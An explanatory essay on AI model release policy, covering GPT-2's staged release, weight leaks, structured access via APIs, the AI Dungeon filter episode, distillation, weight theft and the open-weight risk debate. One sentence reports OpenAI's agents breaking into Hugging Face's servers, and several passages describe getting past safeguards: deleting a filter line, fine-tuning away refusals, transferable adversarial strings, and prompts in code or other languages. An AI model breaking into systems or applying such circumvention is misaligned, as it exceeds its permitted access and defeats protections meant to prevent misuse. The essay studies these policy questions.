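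The most practical objection was that others could build the model again. In August, OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a language model of the full size. Within days, two master's students at Brown University put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students trained it despite having no experience in language modelling. They adapted published code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had rated well. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test texts, the copy predicted words about as well as the original.

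OpenAI had foreseen this in February, so the replication does not refute OpenAI's claims, but it does limit how much staging can have achieved. Withholding the weights delayed a public model of this size by about six months, and the last three months of staging added little protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent for other projects.

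Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, argued that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from similar models. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and settings, so outsiders could train detectors on the full model's writing without its weights. But OpenAI found that detection depended heavily on how a user sampled from the model, and a fixed collection could not cover settings OpenAI had not tried or versions that other people might fine-tune. Cohen was probably right that detector research needed the model itself, but nobody measured how much of this research the delay held up.

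### What the absence of observed misuse can show

OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2, which could mean that the delay worked and gave people time to prepare. It could also mean that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, or that capable groups misused it where OpenAI wasn't looking. OpenAI said that misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent, which lends some support to the idea that GPT-2 was too unreliable.

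To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparison, such as a similar model released all at once to a similar public. The larger models that others published in the autumn of 2019 might have served as a rough one if someone had monitored their use in the same way. Researchers could also compare misuse of GPT-2 before and after the full model's release in November. A sharp rise would suggest that withholding the full model had prevented some misuse. OpenAI's published findings could not include this comparison because they came out with the final release.

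There is better evidence about what people learned. OpenAI and its partners measured how credible GPT-2's text was, built detectors and found out how unreliable they were, and showed that fine-tuned versions of the model could produce propaganda. Much of this work required access to the larger models, which partners could have had even if the public release had not been delayed. Staging mainly ensured that some of the results were available before the full model was released.

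GPT-2's staged release also influenced other laboratories. Grover's developers first withheld its large versions while they studied detection. Hugging Face declined to publish the large version of a conversational model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter variant of its text generator, noting that this matched the public sizes of GPT-2 and Grover. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The EFF had feared that GPT-2's example would lead large private laboratories to see withholding research as acceptable. Large companies did become more closed after GPT-2, as Solaiman's later survey found, but they also had commercial reasons to do so.

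### From one release to publication norms

GPT-2 started a broader argument about publication norms, the shared expectations about what AI researchers should publish, when, and after what checks. Biologists and computer security experts had debated such questions for years, but machine learning researchers mostly published everything. The EFF gave a good reason for doing so, noting that a great deal of new research followed within months of Google releasing its language model BERT with code and weights in 2018.

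The Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, held a discussion on the subject soon after the February announcement and then began a longer project. Peter Eckersley, its research director, called the staged release a useful experiment that had revealed many subtle questions about when and how to publish. OpenAI's 2019 report recommended frameworks for weighing the trade-offs, shared arrangements for analysing risk, and better channels of communication between organisations. The last recommendation came from OpenAI's difficulty in discussing unreleased models with other groups, because the systems were proprietary and it was often unclear whom to ask. Gokaslan and colleagues also tried several times to reach GPT-2's makers about technical details and got no answer.

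In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations on responsible publication for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and research leaders to review those harms early in a project and praise staff who pointed them out. It asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and send risky papers through a separate process. This advice suits a field whose main product is the research paper, but it applies less well to a company that sells access to a model and may never submit a paper about it. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, criticised the focus on publication for a related reason.

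In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University called for community norms on releasing foundation models. They broke the decision down into what to release, to whom, when and how. They also proposed a review board to judge researchers' applications for access. Each application would describe a project, the kind of access it needed and a plan for limiting risks.

A year earlier, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar proposal in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), suggesting a neutral board for staged release. With GPT-2, OpenAI chose the stages, selected the partners, interpreted their results and decided when to move to the next stage. The EFF had doubted that any single organisation could judge its own work objectively. A neutral board would address this conflict of interest, and could apply the same standard to competing companies so that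 cautious ones would not lose out to the rest. But it would need detailed knowledge of unreleased models and some way to make companies wait, and voluntary norms provide neither.

### How leaks cut the stages short

A staged release works only if the developer can withhold the next stage. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, with the weights to follow. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so the leak left little time to study the hosted version before people could run the model without the company's controls.

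In February 2023, Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It approved applicants case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had not announced LLaMA as a staged release, but the leak let people get the models without its approval, much as Stable Diffusion's leak had let people get that model before its scheduled release. In July, Meta offered the next generation, Llama 2, as a general download.

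The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who hold the weights. If each holder has a one-in-200 chance of passing them on, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 2% with four holders and over 99% with a thousand. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could share the full GPT-2 with a handful of partners at fairly low risk, while sharing weights with a whole research community is likely to lead to a leak. Developers who want many people to test a model before its weights are public therefore have reason to keep it on their own servers until then.

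### Staging a model behind an API

Most leading developers now keep their best models on their own servers, and the term "staged release" has become looser. It can refer to any plan that starts with limited access and expands it as the developer finds and fixes problems.

A developer may first offer a weaker version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or offer the full model to fewer users. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020 to people it admitted from a waiting list, and dropped the list in November 2021. A developer may also start with fewer functions. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the public use the model only with text and gave image interpretation first to a single partner, Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind people. Developers can also hold back fine-tuning and software that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself.

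These methods test different things. Staging by size lets anyone experiment, including people with bad intentions, but may miss an ability that only the largest version has. Staging by user tests the actual model, but on people who may differ from the eventual public. Customers who pass a background check can help find faults and accidental harm, but their good behaviour is weak evidence of what a fraudster would do. This weakness also applies to the phased releases of 2026, which depended heavily on selecting users. Holding back functions avoids both problems for the functions already on offer, but leaves the others untested.

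An API makes mistakes easier to correct, because the provider can go back a stage by removing a function or returning to a smaller group of users. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only have withheld the next size. Being able to go back also makes skipping a stage less risky, especially when a new model is only slightly better than those already available. Staging is most valuable when a model is a large advance, or when the developer doubts its own tests and safeguards.

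### A closed stage before the weights

For models whose weights will become public, the two meanings can be combined. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, lists staged release among the controls that developers should use where appropriate, along with independent audits and adversarial testing. It advises developers that plan to publish weights to start with a closed stage or with structured access, meaning controlled use through the developer's own systems. They should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and they are confident enough in their handling of the risks. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest testing.

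This order makes sense because the developer takes the irreversible step last. But the guidelines do not define a "sufficient" period in weeks or months, and a period without incidents has the same competing explanations as the lack of observed misuse of GPT-2. Even a long hosted stage without incidents also reveals little about what people will do once they have the weights and can remove the safeguards. To find that out beforehand, the developer has to let testers remove the safeguards during the closed stage and see what the model can then do.

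## What is structured access, and how is it meant to prevent misuse?

In a staged release, the developer decides which files people receive and when, but has little control over how people use the weights once they have them. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes that developers keep the model themselves where they can and let people use it remotely. His main example is GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved customers through its API.

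Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should stop people from causing harm with the system, deliberately or by accident, and from getting round the controls by altering the system or building their own version of it.

### A model as information and as a tool

Shevlane starts from the idea that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on a file of model weights. On a suitable computer, they can also use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer can therefore publish the file, or keep it and let people use the model. Shevlane compares the second option to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

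After GPT-2, the debate on publication norms was mostly about which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thinks this question is too narrow because it overlooks the option of lending out the tool. He thinks developers should ask how to structure access to a technology, and treat publication as one part of the answer.

Some laboratories that make DNA to order already control access in a similar way. They screen each order in case someone wants to make a biological weapon, and they send the customer the DNA but not the machine that prints it. As these machines become more common, some people want manufacturers to build in locks that limit what DNA the machines can print.

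### Why withholding part of the software fails

Selective disclosure, which means publishing some information and withholding the rest, works well for facts. A country can say how many nuclear warheads it has and keep their locations secret. Software is harder to disclose selectively because it is closer to a set of instructions with many uses, some good and some harmful. Shevlane sees no way to share only the part that allows the good uses, since anyone with enough of the software to use it at all can also use it for harm.

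He illustrates this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often "unethical, biased or offensive", so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies, while users who could not replace the code got no text at all. Shevlane accepts that people willing to look for the missing code might be more responsible on average, but he considers withholding it an imprecise and insecure way to control use. People who wanted the offensive replies might be just as willing to look for it.

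Similarly, GPT-2's smaller versions wrote less convincing fake news than the full model but were also worse at harmless tasks. Shevlane therefore classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure. OpenAI could not control how people used or modified each version.

A developer can't take back a published model, so it also has to predict the model's effects before release. Those effects may change later if new tools make the model more dangerous or more people want to misuse it. Shevlane connects this problem to the Collingridge dilemma in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of his argument. The dilemma is the theory that a technology's effects become clear only when it is too late to reverse them. A developer that has kept the model can still withdraw it or narrow what it does. Recipients of a model's files can also pass them on to others, as happened with LLaMA a year after Shevlane's chapter,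 whereas a developer that hosts its model can require every user to log in.

### The difference from structured transparency

Structured access grew out of an older idea called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) says that a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces set rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport signals whether a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents.

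Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts and illustrate them with a letter. The envelope hides the text from the postal service (input privacy). The writer leaves out anything sensitive that the reader might otherwise work out (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote the letter (input verification), and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it (output verification). The letter travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows, so nobody else can change what happens to it (flow governance).

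Structured transparency controls what people know about an AI system, while structured access also controls what they can do with it. A company can let thousands of people use a model while telling them almost nothing about its design. The two ideas overlap when a researcher sends the company an analysis to run on a private model and gets back only the results.

The idea of structured transparency also helps explain a weakness of hosting. Trask and colleagues describe a *copy problem*: whoever shares information loses technical control over it. A developer that hosts its model keeps control of the weights, but users lose control of the questions and documents they send to the developer's servers. Trask and colleagues also describe a *recursive oversight problem*, in which an overseer who prevents misuse learns a great deal and could misuse that information. Cryptography could in principle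 let a company check a request for signs of misuse without reading it. In 2020, however, the methods needed either heavy computation or extensive communication between the parties, and there was no general-purpose software for widespread use.

### Controls on use, modification and reproduction

Shevlane calls the limits on what people do with a system *use controls*. A developer can build them into the software, for example by training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or by adding a second model that blocks certain outputs. It can also build them into the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Google combined both types in an image-recognition service. The service recognised the faces of only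 certain celebrities, and Google limited who could use that feature.

*Modification and reproduction controls* protect the use controls. If a developer publishes everything, users can retrain the model on what the developer left out. They can also repeat the original training with different data, or without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Vetting also fails if people can easily reproduce the system, because they can give their copy to anyone.

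Both kinds of control can work on a model that runs on the user's own hardware (local deployment) or on the developer's servers (cloud deployment), but not equally well.

| Control | On the user's hardware | On the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls in software | Safer training or an output filter, which the user may be able to remove | The same measures, out of the user's reach |
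| Use controls in procedures | Selected recipients and licence keys that expire, but no direct monitoring | Vetting, rules for each type of use, limits on volume, monitoring and account closures |
| Controls on modification | Experimental methods that make a model hard to fine-tune | Users can make only the changes that the developer offers |
| Controls on reproduction | Users can examine the files and collect unlimited outputs | Users can collect outputs, up to a quota |

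Shevlane lists several experimental protections for local models. Some researchers have made a model so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins its performance. Others have trained models that work properly only with a secret key. He still considers local models hard to protect and warns that a determined attacker might recover a protected one. Some models have to run locally because, as with a self-driving car, they can't rely on a constant internet connection. The manufacturer can at least put the software inside hardware that is difficult to open.

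With cloud deployment, the developer can change the rules for using a model after release and allow some modifications while refusing others. It can also share the model's outputs without offering an interface. DeepMind, for example, first used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures of proteins from the COVID-19 virus and gave biologists only the predictions. The main practical drawback is cost, since many university laboratories can't afford to host a model for the public.

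### One application to use GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API rather than as a download. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations other than big companies could have run such large and expensive models themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, because it could adjust access afterwards. Only the last is Shevlane's reason for structured access. Since the API was also meant to earn money, we can't tell from GPT-3 whether a company would accept these controls if they cost it money.

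Suppose a small company wanted to build a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren on GPT-3 in early 2021. OpenAI would have had to admit the company to the API, and then review the tutor before it went live. The reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this type of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the company would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. A tutor that answered only mathematics questions would probably have done well, because OpenAI was most worried about applications that let people produce large amounts of any text they liked.

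At this stage, OpenAI relied mainly on the applicant's own description to learn who it was and what it planned. A company could lie about its purpose or honestly misjudge its users. Reviewing each application also takes time. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, it reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for API access (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021, customers were using the model in more than 300 apps, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

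Once the company's program is approved, a pupil can type in a question. The program adds it to a fixed template that contains two mathematics questions with answers and a question about an American election, followed by a polite refusal. GPT-3 is supposed to continue this pattern, so it should answer questions about triangles and refuse to write a history essay. OpenAI receives the whole template and could notice if the company later made it more open-ended.

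But the template is only a set of examples, so a pupil may find a wording that gets past it. OpenAI also receives the request through the company's account and may not know which pupil wrote it. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Safety best practices*, recommends attaching a scrambled code for each end user, though this is optional. With the codes, OpenAI can trace misuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt service for the company's other customers.

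OpenAI could then pass the text through a content filter, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe or harmful. The results show how often a customer's users produce forbidden content, but filters miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, it banned adult content altogether because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable cases. Better models have not solved the problem. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face wanted to investigate using leading closed models. Their safeguards misclassified some of the work as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

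Monitoring covers many requests over time. One paragraph of advertising from the mathematics tutor might be an accident, but thousands would suggest that someone is using it to produce spam. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews what the company learned from almost two years of running its API. By then, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

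OpenAI also learned from monitoring that one of its precautions was poorly chosen. It had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because past disinformation campaigns had used long articles. A trial with longer outputs showed that the limit made little difference to how often users broke the rules, which OpenAI could not have learned from copies of GPT-3 running on other people's machines. It came to think that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater danger. But we can't tell from the number of users OpenAI stopped how many it missed, and it admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy.

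If a tutoring app built on GPT-3 breaks OpenAI's rules, OpenAI can require changes or cut off the app's access. It may then find out whether the misuse stops or reappears under another account. Cutting off access can't erase text that GPT-3 has already written, and it can take a working product away from pupils who did nothing wrong.

### What went wrong with AI Dungeon

OpenAI had to use these controls on Latitude, the start-up that makes AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what their characters do and a language model continues the story. The game started in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but exempted Latitude. The exemption was strange, because the game would continue almost any story, and OpenAI considered such open-ended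 applications easy to misuse.

In 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories involving children. Players had noticed from the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and had posted warnings online. A reviewer who read those posts could have anticipated the problem.

OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude introduced a filter, which flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and planned to have people review the flagged stories. Many players were furious, including some who wrote sexual fiction only about adults and thought of their stories as private.

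In its own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it had noticed the problem and raised it with OpenAI, its only supplier of language models at the time. OpenAI then let it either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut it down, so it rushed out a poor filter and wrongly banned some players, including some who had not written the forbidden content because the model had produced it unprompted. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data, and Latitude says that OpenAI's base model contained such data too. Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021.

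The case supports Shevlane's claim that hosting gives a developer more control. OpenAI forced a change in a popular product, which it could not have done while the game ran on a downloaded copy of GPT-2. But the controls took effect late, after vetting had failed, and much of the burden fell on innocent players.

### Copying and theft

These controls depend on users not having an equally good model of their own. Researchers have recovered some information about hosted models through their interfaces, so hosting does not keep a model completely secret. Competitors have a stronger commercial reason to copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

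Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Shevlane had suggested quotas as a defence against copying, but a quota for each account does little if one organisation can open thousands of accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three American security agencies warned that six firms based in China had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale.

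A model trained on another model's outputs may gain that model's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of someone who copies a model's hacking skills and uses them in attacks that the original would have refused to help with. OpenAI now tries especially hard to protect the reasoning that a model produces before its final answer, because that reasoning is valuable training material. In the company's own tests, automated attempts to recover it succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests do not cover copying from ordinary answers, which customers have to be able to see.

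Someone who steals the weights escapes the use controls. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in a 2024 study that weights were vulnerable to theft by capable states, and that protecting them adequately would take much more investment if AI advanced quickly. The study identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. It also defined five levels of security to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

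RAND has since extended this framework to the know-how behind the models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that know-how is harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few secure servers while ideas spread through code, documents and conversations. They think many leading developers may already take the basic precautions. The top two of their five levels would require restrictions on staff travel and communication, and perhaps government help. The study describes what each level would require but leaves companies to assess themselves, so it doesn't show whether weights are safer now than in 2024.

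Reports from inside OpenAI raise doubts about its security. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone at the company who could access its code could also see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. The charge and the employees' complaints concern secrets in general, and neither shows that anyone has taken a model's weights.

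How well structured access prevents misuse depends on who is attempting it. An ordinary fraudster who loses an API account may have no equally good model to turn to. Losing an account matters much less to a state that can steal the weights or a company that can train a close imitation.

### Who should make the access decisions?

Structured access gives the developer a great deal of power. The developer can decide who uses a model and for what, it may favour whatever earns the most money, and outsiders may have no way to hold it to account. GPT-3's early history provides some support for these concerns. OpenAI granted Microsoft, a major investor, an exclusive licence to the underlying technology while other companies applied for API access. Latitude, whose game used GPT-3, had to change the game at short notice because OpenAI, its only supplier, demanded it.

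Shevlane replies that the developer doesn't have to make these decisions alone. Governments could decide which abilities developers may offer and to whom, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. They could also require companies to let outside researchers study a model. Alternatively, independent civil society bodies could set the standards, or a neutral third party could take over the decisions. He also suggests a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access. This service would help laboratories that can't afford to host their own models.

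He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power widely. Each person who downloads it can use it as they like but has no say in how others use it. If "democratising" AI means that people decide together how it is used, an open release can make this harder, because nobody can enforce what they decide. Wider availability also doesn't necessarily help the weak most. If handcuffs were on sale everywhere, the police would still be the ones with the legal right to make arrests, and an employee who can download surveillance software still can't make the boss submit to it.

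These examples apply better to tools of control than to general-purpose language models. A group that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a neglected language has a model that no company can take back, even if the group gains no influence over anyone else. Latitude's experience supports the same point. It changed its main supplier and rebuilt its game so that it no longer depended on a single supplier. Competition between suppliers helped Latitude without any of the institutions that Shevlane proposed.

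Events have only partly supported his reply. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues credited structured access with shaping research and policy debate, but found that developers still had no clear guidance. They also warned that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to investors. Governments have since become more involved, and the restricted releases of 2026 raised the question of whether the state should control the customer lists. State control could reduce a company's power without giving users any more say. Kembery and colleagues recommend that governments also consider how to help people who lose access to a model they rely on, a problem that Shevlane's proposals leave largely unresolved.

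## What does research say about making weights downloadable?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls that structured access depends on, but lets people use the model in ways that a hosted service would not allow. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 set out the main positions on when this trade-off is worthwhile. They differ mostly over how dangerous current models are and whether supporters or opponents of a release must prove their case.

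### What changes when the weights are public

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, name five properties that set open-weight models apart: wider access, deeper customisation, use on private hardware, the developer's inability to recall a released model, and its inability to monitor how the model is used. However, many people run open-weight models through hosting companies, which know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

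Users can also remove the safeguards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain that users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of inference code. They also say that fine-tuning can undo trained refusals and add harmful skills, though adding skills is harder than removing a filter because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise.

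The weights of one model can help people attack other models. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. Strings found this way also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose developers had not published their weights.

Well-meaning users can also damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which standard tests often missed this damage.

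A developer that discovers a problem can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Seger and colleagues point out that ordinary software updates usually benefit the user, while a safety update to a model often takes away something the model could do. People who want the old behaviour have a reason to keep the old version. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence forbids military use, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used its models for military purposes.

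### What open weights make possible

Much of what scientists know about language models comes from studying open ones. Kapoor and colleagues list research on how a model's internal parts produce an answer, on watermarks (hidden marks that identify generated text), and on the attacks described above. Some projects need a model without safety filters. For example, one group used language models to simulate how people behave, including their toxic comments, which most hosted models would have suppressed.

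A downloaded model also stays the same. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* that a firm that builds a product on an API faces a similar risk, because the provider may change or remove the model without warning.

Privacy is another benefit. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records or account details to the developer. People can also adapt a model to their own language, as with Latxa for Basque, and change the limits on its output.

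Open weights also help smaller companies compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024, and a firm that downloads them avoids this expense. But the firm still needs chips to run them, and a few suppliers dominate that market.

These benefits have limits. Developers of open models lack the records of user conversations that closed competitors use to improve their products. Kapoor and colleagues found that the economic benefits were largely undocumented. Over a year later, Özcan and colleagues still had to infer them from studies of open science and open-source software.

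### The case for withholding some models

Seger and colleagues believe open release has done more good than harm so far. They warn about "highly capable" models, which perform a broad range of mental tasks about as well as people or better. Such models might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Seger and colleagues argue that some of these models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but may become safe to publish later as society's defences improve.

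A common reply is to point to open-source software, where publishing the code usually helps defenders more than attackers. To test whether this also holds for AI, Seger and colleagues use five factors that Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed earlier: whether each side would have got the information anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on a defence, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix spreads.

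Software does well on these factors. Attackers would often have found a flaw without the published code, programmers can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair. But nobody understands AI models well enough to be sure of finding the cause of a harmful behaviour, repairs are often partial, and many copies will never receive them. Some defences also require changes in society, since updating a model can't make people better at recognising a fake phone call. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance differs with each model and each use.

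Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can achieve many of the aims of openness by other means. Developers can give auditors deep access, pay members of the public to report safety failures, let vetted firms build new applications, and give the public a say in how they develop AI. Seger and colleagues also suggest that if a developer has to keep adding safeguards between the stages of a staged release, it should expect misuse after it publishes the weights, because users can then remove those safeguards.

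The alternatives do not fully replace open release. OpenAI's trial of a reward scheme for ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions but few problems that its own testers had missed. A company can also pick a lenient auditor, which is why Seger and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory audits. A well-known hospital could perhaps persuade a developer to give it a private copy, but an unknown start-up or a small language community might not be able to. With an open release, neither would need to persuade the developer.

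### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody can recall published weights, but they think critics should show that a release adds to the risk from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They propose six steps for assessing this marginal risk, based on how computer security experts analyse threats. One worked example is automated search for software security flaws.

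The analyst first describes the threat, which in this case is lone hackers, small groups or states using a model to find flaws in software they want to break into.

The next step is to assess the risk that already exists without open models. Attackers have long used free testing kits such as Metasploit, as well as "fuzzers", programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks. Attackers also have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

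The analyst then looks at existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. They run the same search tools on their own software, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.

The analyst doesn't estimate what open models add until the fourth step. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, since a provider can't easily tell whether a request to find flaws comes from an attacker or from a programmer who wants to fix them. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both models found the flaw.

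The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could deal with any added risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

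They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but the last assumption now looks doubtful. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts tended to think AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because it was very good at finding flaws. The 2024 conclusion therefore doesn't show whether it is safe to publish a model with similar skills today.

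Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite result, finding a considerable marginal risk. Photo editors and face-swapping programs already existed, but open image generators let people with little skill make such images of a particular person, and some run on a phone. The researchers saw little hope of stopping the spread of the general models, but more hope in acting against the images and against models that people had adapted to produce them.

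They then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk and two gave some. Only a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, completed all six steps. It found that photorealistic images of this kind made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it covered. It traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion models and examined the weaknesses of several possible defences. The paper by Seger and colleagues was one of the six incomplete studies. Its discussion of cyberattacks identified no clear attackers and did not compare open models with closed ones.

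Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They chose and scored the seven studies themselves, and some of the team worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. Their review shows that existing research had mostly not demonstrated a large added risk, but this is not evidence that the risk was small.

### Can small additions accumulate?

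One reply to the marginal-risk argument is that many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model raises the chance that a certain attack succeeds by one percentage point over the best previous open model. Assessors would find a small marginal risk each time, but after ten releases the chance would be ten points higher.

This happens if assessors update the baseline after each release. The framework partly avoids the problem because its second and third steps measure risk and defences "absent open foundation models", so they count the effect of all open models together. But it also permits other baselines, and a developer will naturally compare its new model with those already online. That comparison is relevant to the developer's own decision, since holding back one model prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable one.

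A government needs a fixed baseline to measure how much open models as a group have changed the danger. It should also count improvements in defences since that baseline, which may offset some of the added risk. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep two baselines, but it does not show that the total risk is large. Zhang notes that assessors often find it difficult to agree on a common baseline.

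### A defence of openness for the present

Eiras and colleagues support responsible open release in what they call the near term and the mid term. They define these stages by technology and adoption, without dates. In the near term, people experiment with existing methods. In the mid term, use becomes widespread and developers scale up the same methods, with predictable gains. The long term begins with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable. They place catastrophic risks, such as chemical warfare, in the long term. They expect misuse before then to consist mainly of harms such as scams, harassment and disinformation.

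They dispute four common claims about closed models:

- *Closed models have stronger safeguards.* Users have got round these safeguards by writing in code or in another language, or by fine-tuning through an API.
- *Developers can always withdraw a closed model.* Some customers hold copies on their own machines, and one early customer leaked a model from the French company Mistral.
- *Governments can make closed developers safer through regulation.* Criminals can build and sell their own models regardless.
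- *The developer has to solve every safety problem.* Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials and equipment, and internet providers, social media companies and the police can all intervene.

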